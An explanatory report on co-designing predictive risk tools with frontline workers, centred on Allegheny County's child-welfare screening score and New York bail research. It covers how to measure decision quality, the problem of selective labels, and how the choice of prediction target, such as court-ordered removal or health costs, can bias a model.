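# Designing predictive decision-support tools with frontline workers: what to predict and how to support human judgement

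## Frontline decisions and how a risk score enters them

A predictive decision-support tool is a computer program that shows a worker a statistical prediction about a person or a family and leaves the decision to the worker. Its users are frontline workers, people who decide individual cases in direct contact with the public or its records: the screener who answers a child-protection hotline, say, or the nurse who judges how urgently a patient needs a doctor. One of the best-documented examples comes from Allegheny County, the part of Pennsylvania that includes Pittsburgh. Call screeners there have worked with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016, and the county's own web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. (DHS is the county's Department of Human Services.)

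Before workers can use any such program, someone has to choose which outcome it predicts and what it displays. Co-design means that frontline workers help make both choices, rather than only commenting on a finished tool.

### Discretion, time and capacity

Law and agency policy leave part of a decision to frontline workers' discretion, and how much they leave depends on the case. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) describes the two classes into which Pennsylvania law sorts reports about children. Child Protective Service reports allege abuse, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Service reports concern a risk of harm, for example from neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and staff may either send the family for investigation (screen in) or close the report without one (screen out). The Allegheny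 Family Screening Tool (AFST) is used only for these discretionary decisions. General Protective Service reports made up about 82 percent of referrals (the reports an agency receives) in the period after the county introduced the tool.

Allegheny County received more than 10,000 General Protective Service calls in 2016 (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017), and a county summary of research on its tool gives a figure of more than 80 intake decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) sat with the county's screeners and supervisors as they worked. The two supervisors they watched made 14 screening decisions in a total of an hour and a half. That is between six and seven minutes each, including some time spent thinking aloud for the researchers.

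The caller may know little, but the county's databases hold more than anyone can weigh systematically in a few minutes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes hundreds of data elements on the children and adults in a referral, including demographics, criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The county introduced the score to condense those records into one number, mainly for calls where the caller's account leaves the danger unclear.

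Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to the same kinds of records and had to review the relevant ones, but they had no assessment tool. Allegheny County DHS reports that screeners sent nearly 50 percent of the lowest-risk referrals for investigation and closed about a quarter of the highest-risk referrals without one. If "risk" here means the model's estimate, these figures show that screeners and the model often disagreed, but not how many of those disagreements were the screeners' mistakes.

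### Checklists, predictive models and automation

Child welfare agencies had risk tools long before machine learning, and most still rely on them. These tools are usually checklists. A worker answers a short, fixed set of questions about the family, and the answers determine the family's risk level. About two thirds of US states use a version of one such product, Structured Decision Making.

Developers build a predictive model from past cases whose outcomes are on record. They estimate how strongly each recorded feature is associated with the outcome, then apply the resulting formula to new cases. For the first version of the AFST, its developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 features available at screening. The program pulls these features from administrative databases, so the worker does not enter them.

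Allegheny County DHS considers checklists weak because they rely on workers to fill them in. Forms must be short, people make mistakes, and subjective questions let bias in. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) objects that predictive models base risk on the characteristics of clients in earlier cases and lose sight of the individual family's circumstances. Having a worker fill in the form has an advantage here, since the worker has at least heard about the family recently.

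The evidence favours predictive models for identifying the children most at risk. The county cites a Californian study that compared the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model ranked as most at risk with an equally large group whom the Structured Decision Making form ranked highest. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, against 50.3 percent of the form's group; for a substantiated allegation of abuse, the figures were 33.0 and 12.8 percent. However, its first author, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, also belonged to the team that built the Allegheny model, and the study measured how well each instrument sorted children, not what workers do once they see the result.

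Under automation, software would open or close investigations without a person deciding. The AFST does not do this. The distinction between support and automation is not entirely sharp, though, because an agency can set the software to fill in an answer that stands unless somebody changes it. Allegheny has done so for some referrals.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) makes the customary distinction between actuarial assessment, which relies on associations in data between an outcome and recorded risk factors, and clinical assessment, which is the subjective judgement of a professional. Psychologists have long debated which predicts better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two and found that the statistical method did as well or better in nearly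 all of them. A meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 comparisons. Clinicians did better in eight, and the rest split about evenly between wins for the formula and ties. Meehl also gave the standard example of when a formula should be overruled. It may predict very well whether a man goes to the cinema on a given evening, but it will fail on the evening after he breaks his leg, and anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. Researchers still disagree about how often professionals really know a fact of that kind and how often they only think they do. Most of this research compared formulas with unaided experts, so it does not show how well people combine a formula with their own judgement, as screeners do when they look at a score before deciding.

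### One referral, step by step

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County is worried about a pupil who keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. She calls the county hotline, or the state hotline, which passes the report to the county. Because the allegation is neglect, the county can choose whether to investigate.

The call screener asks the teacher about the child, the incident and the adults involved, checks the details against official data, and adds other members of the household to the file. The screener then looks the names up in the county's Data Warehouse, a store of linked records from different public services. The screener runs the AFST only when the file is complete. Many calls never reach this step. Of the 32 calls that Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners take, 7 led to a recommendation made with the tool.

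The result is a single number from 1 to 20. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the display, a horizontal bar with low risk at the left end and high risk at the right. The number reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. It is a position on a scale, not a percentage, so a score of 20 does not mean that removal is certain. Removal is also not the same as harm. The county's current web page refers to the likelihood of "harm within two years", but its more detailed paper of April 2024 specifies court-ordered removal, which the records contain. Some workers object to using removal as the target.

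The screener considers the allegation, the records and the score, then recommends screening the report in or out, and may go against the score in either direction. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score and makes the final decision. If the file has too little information, the supervisor can send it back and have the screener ring the teacher again. A report that the supervisor screens out stays on record. If the supervisor screens it in, it goes to a caseworker, who visits the family. The county withholds the score from the caseworker so that it cannot influence the findings of the investigation, or a later decision to open a case or remove a child.

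Both of the 2022 papers by Kawakami and her colleagues describe a score at the top of the scale, 18 or more, as a "mandatory screen-in", which means a supervisor has to go through an override process to close the report. The April 2024 paper, the county's most recent detailed statement of the rule, describes a more elaborate version, with defaults at both ends of the scale and conditions on the children's ages.

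| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | The label "high-risk protocol", no number | Screen in |
| 1 to 12, every child aged 7 or older | The label "low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| Any other combination | The number | None |

What the software does with a score of 10 depends on the children's ages. If the hungry pupil is six, the screener sees the score and the software recommends nothing. If the pupil is nine and has no younger siblings, the software marks the report for closure, and a supervisor has to act to keep it open. A screener who sees the high-risk label cannot tell whether the score is 18 or 20.

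The term "mandatory screen-in" was always too strong, because supervisors can override the default. Allegheny County DHS says they do so regularly, and an early study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues found that they overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. Disagreeing takes effort, however, and some screeners told Kawakami and her colleagues that they felt pressure to go along with the score.

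*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on people and algorithms in child protection, describes a different arrangement, in which a team discusses each referral. The team's notes on one family list three scores (8, 2 and 1) alongside the team's view that the family had used a crisis centre and could benefit from case management.

### Where agencies use these tools in 2026

Predictive tools remain uncommon in American child welfare. Allegheny County's 2024 paper lists Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado as other users. New York City's child welfare agency has used a risk score since 2018 and now runs six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a highly critical article. The original New York model has a different target from Allegheny's, because its developers trained it on cases from 2013 and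 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The agency says it uses its algorithms to decide which cases staff should review first.

The US federal government now wants more agencies to try predictive analytics. On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, announced $6 million for pilots. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), ACF's head, Alex Adams, says that county-level tests have been promising and that the agency wants to support the same work at state level. The formal notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), offers ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years. The uses ACF favours include hotline intake, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, balancing workloads and finding foster homes. ACF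 argues for the tools on the grounds that many manual forms predict poorly and that professional judgement alone is prone to error, particularly where turnover is high and caseloads are large.

OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the ten recipients ACF chose in August: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that there were 21 applications and that only some of the recipients plan to triage hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or on caseworkers' paperwork. Adams told StateScoop that all the projects concern "decision support, not decision making". The pilots were due to start on 30 September 2026, so they will not produce evidence for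 some time.

The notice requires each recipient to monitor its model over time and to consider where workers may override it. One of its objectives is to support "workforce adoption and utilization", and it calls for agencies to engage families and community stakeholders in design. Adoption is a more modest aim than co-design, because an agency could achieve it by training screeners to use a score whose target they had no part in choosing.

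Some AI tools proposed for child welfare would save caseworkers time without predicting anything about a family. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) recommends software that answers caseworkers' questions about policy, summarises long case histories and helps with documentation, and it opposes automating decisions about a child's safety.

### An invented agency

In a simplified example, a child-protection agency receives 100 referrals a week, and its staff can choose whether to investigate each one. The agency has enough investigators for 30, and it cannot borrow staff or carry cases over to the next week. Its screeners must therefore screen out 70 families every week, however worrying the calls are.

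A risk score can change which 30 families the agency investigates, but not how many, so the agency mainly needs a model that ranks the 100 referrals well. A fixed cut-off like Allegheny's would suit this agency badly. In a week when 40 referrals scored 18 or more, the rule would call for ten more investigations than staff could carry out, and in a week when only 12 did, screeners would have 18 places left to fill on other grounds.

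## What makes a decision better, and how to measure it

If screeners at the invented agency started using a risk score, they would probably choose a somewhat different set of 30 to investigate from the week's 100 referrals. Whether those choices would be better depends on the definition of "better", and people who evaluate these tools use at least four.

### Four senses of decision quality

A decision can be good because it agrees with a later outcome or because it leads to less harm for the people concerned. If a screener sends an investigator and the child turns out to be in danger, the decision agrees with the outcome, but it may not reduce harm if the investigator has no help to offer. An unnecessary investigation can also distress a family.

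A better decision can also mean one that treats groups fairly, but measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported families, and a child is in danger in 40 of the Northside families and 20 of the Southside ones. Screeners in both neighbourhoods have the same error rates: they investigate three quarters of the families where a child is in danger and one quarter of the others. In Northside they investigate 45 families, 15 of them needlessly. In Southside they investigate 35, 20 of them needlessly. An investigation is therefore much more likely to be needless in Southside (57 percent) than in Northside (33 percent). In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that a model cannot equalise both the error rates and the share of flagged cases that are mistakes when the outcome is more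 common in one group than in the other.

Finally, a decision should come from a sound and lawful process. A Pennsylvania screener who closed a report of abuse without an investigation would break the law even if the child was safe. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which draws on two years of fieldwork at one agency, describes how algorithms that worked badly made the process less fair. Decisions became inconsistent, and caseworkers had to do extra work to repair the disruption.

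Agreement with later outcomes is the easiest of these to count, and most evaluations of predictive tools rely on it.

### Expected loss and the threshold for acting

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A child welfare screener may close the report on a child who then comes to harm (a false negative), or send an investigator to a family where no harm would have occurred (a false positive). Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, gives both errors equal weight. It is also misleading when harm is rare. If 5 of 100 reported children are in danger, an agency that closes every report is right 95 percent of the time, even though it misses all 5 children.

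Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, weight the errors instead. They set the cost of a false negative at 1 and call the cost of a false positive ℓ. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss per case is:

expected loss = P(false negative) + ℓ × P(false positive)

Suppose a needless investigation is one ninth as bad as a miss. Closing all 100 reports then gives a total loss of 5. If the agency investigates 30 families and finds 4 of the 5 children, it misses one child and makes 26 needless investigations, for a loss of 1 + 26/9, or about 3.9. The lower loss means its decisions are better, even though its accuracy has dropped from 95 to 73 percent.

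The same costs determine how likely harm must be before the agency should act. Let *p* be the probability that a child will come to harm if nobody investigates. Closing the report has an expected cost of *p*, and investigating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × ℓ. Investigating is the better choice when:

(1 − *p*) × ℓ < *p*, which means *p* > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

The threshold is the loss from a needless investigation divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors. If ℓ is one ninth, the agency should investigate whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10 percent. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

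This calculation assumes that an investigation prevents the harm. If it prevented only half of the harm, the 10 percent threshold would rise to about 18 percent. The calculation also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10 percent of families with an estimated 10 percent chance of harm actually come to harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal-justice tools check calibration. Allegheny's score is not a probability, so a screener cannot compare it directly with such a threshold.

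An agency can't determine from data alone how bad a needless investigation is compared with a miss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative, and note that a strict judge and a lenient one may simply prefer different kinds of error. Sometimes the threshold is set by capacity. If the 30th family on the invented agency's list has a 20 percent chance of harm, then regardless of what its staff think, the agency is in effect treating a miss as four times as bad as a needless visit.

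### Judging a decision by what happened next

It is natural to say that a screener decided well if events bore the decision out. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The screener was trying to predict one particular outcome, such as harm to the child.
2. The agency later finds out whether that outcome occurred.
3. The decision did not affect the outcome.
4. A correct prediction shows good judgement, and an incorrect one shows bad judgement.

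The conclusion is that a decision was good if it matches the recorded outcome. All four premises can be false.

Luck affects whether a prediction turns out correct, so a single outcome doesn't show whether the judgement behind it was good. If reports with less than a 10 percent chance of harm should be closed, a screener is right to close one with a 3 percent chance. About three in every hundred such children will still come to harm, but the screeners who closed their reports judged no worse than those who closed the other 97. This is hard to accept after a tragedy, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges and jurors showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Error rates are a fairer test of judgement than single cases because luck evens out over many cases.

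More cases do not help if the agency never learns how they turned out. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which some outcomes are visible only for cases that were decided a certain way. A court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for families that screeners sent for investigation.

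At the invented agency, investigators confirm harm in 12 of the 30 families they visit. Over the following year, new reports lead them to confirm harm in 5 of the 70 families that were screened out. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that were screened out, so it is at least 5/17, or 29 percent. Nobody has checked on most of the other 65 families. If 15 of the 70 cases really involved harm, the miss rate is 15/27, or 56 percent. An agency that heard nothing more about any of the 70 would calculate a miss rate of zero. If a local hospital then became more diligent about reporting injuries, the calculated rate would rise even though the screeners were working as before.

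*Better Together?* found that in Californian investigations between 2014 and 2019, most of the children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody had investigated. That suggests many misses, but some of these children may have been safe at the time of the earlier report.

It is not safe to assume that screened-out families fared like investigated families with the same recorded features, because screeners also act on information that is not in the data. If they close a report because the caller is obviously pursuing a grudge, investigated families that look identical on paper are probably in more trouble than the screened-out family. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that such unrecorded information can badly bias estimates of what would happen under a different bail policy. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski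 and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the workers knew, partly because if screeners always close a certain type of report, there are no investigated cases of that type to learn from.

The decision may also change the outcome. Say an investigator visits a family and arranges treatment for the mother's addiction, and the child is fine a year later. The visit now looks needless in the file, but it may be the reason the child is fine, and nobody can tell from the file alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by defining a correct decision in terms of what would happen without intervention, but they acknowledge that the right decision might also depend on what would happen with intervention.

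Removal from home has the opposite problem. It usually follows an investigation, so screening a family in can make a predicted removal more likely. *Ground(less) Truth* criticises many existing prediction methods for treating decisions and outcomes as independent.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

An agency can measure its decisions using outcomes that another body records for every child, investigated or not. *Better Together?* used hospital admissions in Colorado this way. However, many neglected children never go to a hospital, and admissions still depend on what the agency did or failed to do.

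Where nobody recorded the outcome, an analyst can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the known facts. The invented agency's miss rate is 29 percent if the five known cases of harm are the only ones among the 70 cases that screeners closed, and 85 percent (70/82) if all 70 involved harm. That range is too wide to be much use, but a modest assumption narrows it. If harm is no more common among the closed cases than among the investigated ones (12 in 30, or 40 percent), at most 28 of the 70 involved harm, and the miss rate is at most 70 percent (28/40). Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, ran a check of this type by assuming that the rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court was at most a set multiple of the rate among released defendants.

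Bounds on an algorithm's error rate can help an agency decide whether to replace it, even when the true rate is unknown. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give a test for whether a yes-or-no algorithm already used on two groups of people could be among the best available, given what is known. If the algorithm fails, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An algorithm is fairer, in their sense, when the shares of each group receiving each decision are more similar. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

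Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers fills in some of the missing outcomes. Two judges at the same court might each be randomly assigned 100 defendants, so that the two groups are similar. The strict judge releases 70, and 14 of them fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 80, and 19 fail to appear. If the lenient judge had released all 100, between 19 and 39 would have failed to appear, because anywhere from none to all of the 20 in jail might have done so. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so between 5 and 25 of the 30 jailed by that judge would have failed to appear. Without the lenient judge, the range would be 0 to 30. At a hotline, the more interventionist screeners would reveal more outcomes, because they send more families to be investigated.

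The same approach can measure fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the near-random assignment of cases to New York judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. It attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions.

Researchers can also randomise whether a decision-maker sees a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this lets researchers measure the score's effect on both kinds of error, despite selective labels. Suppose a judge handles two random groups of 1,000 arrested people each and sees scores for only one group. Without scores, the judge releases 700 people without cash bail, and 140 fail to appear. With scores, the judge releases 720, and 130 fail to appear, so there are 10 fewer misses.

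No one can directly count the people who had to post bail but would have come back anyway. But because of random assignment, each group contains about the same number of people who would return if released. The judge released 560 of these people without scores and 590 with scores, so about 30 fewer people faced an unnecessary demand for bail when the judge had scores. The scores reduced the expected loss by 10 + 30ℓ per thousand cases.

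For this to work, the score must affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, and what the judge sees in one case must not influence the decision in the next. A trial at a hotline would also need data on outcomes for the families screened out, so it works best combined with outside records such as hospital admissions.

### Bail decisions in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a model could have improved on the bail decisions of New York judges. They trained it to predict misconduct before trial, mainly failure to appear in court, and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. In the simulations, using the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

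Selective labels made the model hard to evaluate, because it would have released some people whom the judges had jailed, and no one could observe what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the data.

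The judges also seemed inconsistent. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did at reducing crime, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

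A judge might reasonably have aims that the model ignores, which researchers call omitted payoffs, so some decisions that look like mistakes are not. For example, a hotline screener might open a case because a family needs food, without thinking that a court will ever remove the child. Scoring that decision against removal would make it look wrong. Omitted payoffs are less of a problem in bail decisions, because the law restricted what these judges could consider. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked some likely omissions and found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible alongside smaller racial disparities.

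Later work on the same data makes fewer assumptions about what judges want. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether a judge's decisions could be explained without prediction mistakes, allowing for any private information and any preferences based on characteristics such as a defendant's race and age. He and Jens Ludwig, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, applied it to the 25 judges with the most cases and found that at least 20 percent of them made decisions that could not be explained this way. These judges responded too little to differences in risk, and their clearest errors concerned defendants with very low or very high risk. The test detected no prediction mistakes by any of the 25 judges for defendants in the middle of the risk range.

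The test still relies on the assumption that some facts about a defendant affect only the judge's prediction, and not how much the judge minds jailing that person. Otherwise, some set of preferences could explain any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances. If defendants with a certain kind of family were more likely to miss court, and judges were also more reluctant to jail them, compassion could look like a prediction error in the test.

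How much a statistical rule would help depends on the weight given to the harm of jailing someone needlessly. When Rambachan and Ludwig used a rule to decide every case of the error-prone judges, outcomes improved at most of the weights they tried. At weights between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the rule made no difference or made outcomes worse. Rambachan found a clearer advantage when the rule replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. The decisions also date from 2008 to 2013, before New York changed its bail rules in 2019.

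A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a less encouraging result, though for a different tool. The Public Safety Assessment is a points system based on age and criminal history, much simpler than the New York model. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw its recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 percent when the judge had, but the error rate did not improve. Using bounds, they also concluded that following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. One judge made all of these decisions, so the trial provides little evidence of how others would have used the tool.

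## Choosing the outcome to predict

Courts record whether defendants appear, which is close to what bail judges are legally required to predict. Child-protection screeners want to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records this. Developers therefore have to train a screening score on a recorded outcome, such as a new report, an injury or a removal from home.

### Constructs, proxies and targets

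A construct is something people care about but cannot record directly, such as a patient's need for care. A proxy is a recorded outcome that stands in for the construct. The prediction target is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. In Allegheny County, the construct is roughly danger to a child, and the target is court-ordered removal from home within two years.

The target is one part of the model specification, which states what the model predicts, for whom, at what moment, over what period and from which data. Small changes to the specification can matter a good deal. For example, removal within thirty days is a different target from removal within two years. Allegheny's screeners see the highest score among all the children in a report, which is different from a score for one child.

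*Ground(less) Truth* divides building a model into two steps, measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, developers decide which recorded data will stand for the construct. In the prediction step, they train a model to estimate that stand-in from what is known at the time of the decision. The prediction step fails if the model ranks families poorly, even when removal is a good stand-in for danger. If removals have little to do with danger, the agency has chosen a bad target, however well the model forecasts removals.

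Developers can find a bad model by testing it on cases they held back from training. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100. Allegheny County DHS's 2019 methodology report gives an AUC of 76 percent for the second version of the AFST, with 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children. These figures measure how well the tool predicts removals, so they cannot show whether removal is the right outcome to predict.

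A thought experiment called the oracle test is more useful here. *Ground(less) Truth* credits it to Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, who studied the first version of the AFST. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still be worrying about using it. An oracle for removal would identify every child whom a judge will remove within two years. It would miss a child whose injuries nobody ever notices, and it might flag a child who is safe today but whose only parent will die next year. Improving the algorithm would not fix either problem.

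### How a proxy departs from its construct

A proxy may capture the construct better for some groups than for others. Imagine two groups of reported children in which harm is equally common, at 10 percent. In group A, 60 percent of the cases of harm lead to removal. In group B only 30 percent do, perhaps because teachers, doctors and police officers see less of those families. To keep things simple, assume that courts never remove a child who has not come to harm. Then:

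group A: 10% × 60% = 6% removed

group B: 10% × 30% = 3% removed

A perfect model of removal therefore gives the average child a risk of 6 percent in group A and 3 percent in group B. If every child has their group's average risk and the agency investigates scores above 5 percent, it will investigate all the families in group A and none in group B, although the children are in equal danger.

When danger varies within each group, the scores also rank individual children in the wrong order. A child in group A with a 12 percent chance of harm scores 7.2 percent, while a child in group B with a 20 percent chance scores 6 percent. Tests on new cases would not reveal the error, because 6 percent of children in group A and 3 percent in group B would be removed, as predicted. An agency that knew the 60 and 30 percent figures could recover the true risk by dividing each score by its group's figure.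 But it would need a record of harm to calculate those figures, and it chose to predict removals because it had no such record.

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) points out that American doctors typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients than in white ones, so early cancers in Black patients may be underrepresented among biopsy results. Even when the biopsies are highly reliable, a model that reproduces their results can be a poor guide to who has cancer.

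The recorded outcome may also depend on what earlier decision-makers did. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 86 percent. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the strange rule that having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that gave priority to patients with the highest predicted risk would have given asthmatic patients lower priority.

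Tal explains that the doctors needed to know who would die if every patient got the same care, but the data showed who died under the care each patient actually got. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It arose even though the deaths were counted correctly and the doctors cared about deaths. Choosing a better outcome to record does not remove it, and the most direct way to collect the missing data would be to withhold the extra treatment from asthmatics. Developers instead have to infer who would die under the same care, using assumptions about how treatment affects survival. Tal thinks they should treat the remaining error as physicists treat the error in atomic clocks. No clock matches the ideal definition of the second exactly, so physicists estimate how far each one is off and include that in its stated uncertainty.

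The same thing could happen at a hotline that predicted injuries. If investigators were particularly good at protecting the toddlers of parents with drug problems, those toddlers would have few recorded injuries, and the model would rate them as fairly safe. *Ground(less) Truth* cites a finding by Amanda Coston and colleagues that models trained on observed outcomes systematically underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

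The period over which a tool predicts an outcome can also be wrong for the decision. A longer period gives developers more events to learn from, but more of those events will have nothing to do with the call. One Allegheny supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that any measure of screeners' decisions should count only placements and new reports within 90 days. After that, a child may enter care because of something no screener could have foreseen, such as the death of a single mother.

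Finally, the cases with a recorded outcome may differ from the cases the tool will score. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a data scientist who was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The first version predicted test results accurately, but the data scientist realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, whereas the tool would score everyone who came in. The accuracy figures had not revealed the problem because the model was evaluated on patients selected in the same way. The team found no workable way round this and gave up the project.

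Allegheny's developers faced a similar gap. They had 82,211 records of children in referrals from 2010 to 2014, but used only the 45,801 in which screeners had sent the family for investigation to build the second version of the AFST. The county applies the tool to every discretionary report, including the kinds that screeners used to close.

### Health costs as a proxy for need

The best-known example of a bad target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm was meant to measure need for care, but its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost.

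The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score, just as a child in group B had to be in more danger. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm marked for automatic enrolment. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 percent if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally.

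The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on its own national data. Together they tried a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, and the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score shrank by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Researchers now use the term "label choice bias" for bias that comes from the choice of target.

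Encouragingly, the remedy in this case was mainly to choose a different column of data. Hospitals have diagnoses and laboratory results, which measure illness much more directly than bills do. These records also have gaps, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. Child-protection agencies have less data to choose from.

### The case for predicting removal

The AFST's developers would have preferred to predict latent risk, the harm a child would suffer if nobody acted on the report (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017, *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*). To model that directly, they would have needed records of reported children whom the county had left entirely alone for two years, but no such data exist. Screeners had sent about half of the children in the historical records for investigation, and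 what happened next depended partly on that decision.

The first version of the tool dealt with this by predicting two outcomes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes them as removal within two years if the county screens the report in, and a new report within two years if the county screens it out. The screener saw only one score, the highest that any child received on either scale. If one child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and a younger sibling scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15.

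In November 2018 the county dropped the second target. Its 2019 report gives several reasons:

- A high score for new reports could simply mean that separated parents were fighting over custody and kept calling the hotline about each other.
- Racial disproportion was greater at the point of referral than at any later stage, so a model that predicted referrals overrepresented Black children.
- Screeners did not find that the calls with high scores were the ones that seemed to need investigating.
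- When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the score for new reports added nothing to the score for removal.

Removal is arguably a better measure of serious danger than a new report, which an angry neighbour can cause. Allegheny County DHS defines the target as safety problems so significant that a judge orders the child's removal, so someone outside the agency has looked at the evidence.

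The two-year period was also deliberate. Vaithianathan and colleagues wanted to predict what they call "long arc" risk, an idea borrowed from medicine, where a readmission risk score prompts doctors to look beyond the immediate crisis. Screeners already concentrate on the allegation, so a score that repeated their judgement of it would add little. The developers instead chose one that would tell screeners about the family's longer-term prospects.

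An obvious objection is that the model predicts what the authorities will do, not what will happen to the child. The developers accept that this concern is valid, and they tested it by comparing the scores with records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Hospital staff do not decide which children to remove, so a link between scores and injuries is evidence that the scores reflect harm. The figures below are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk referral with the odds after any other referral. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

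| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury classed as abusive | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm category | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
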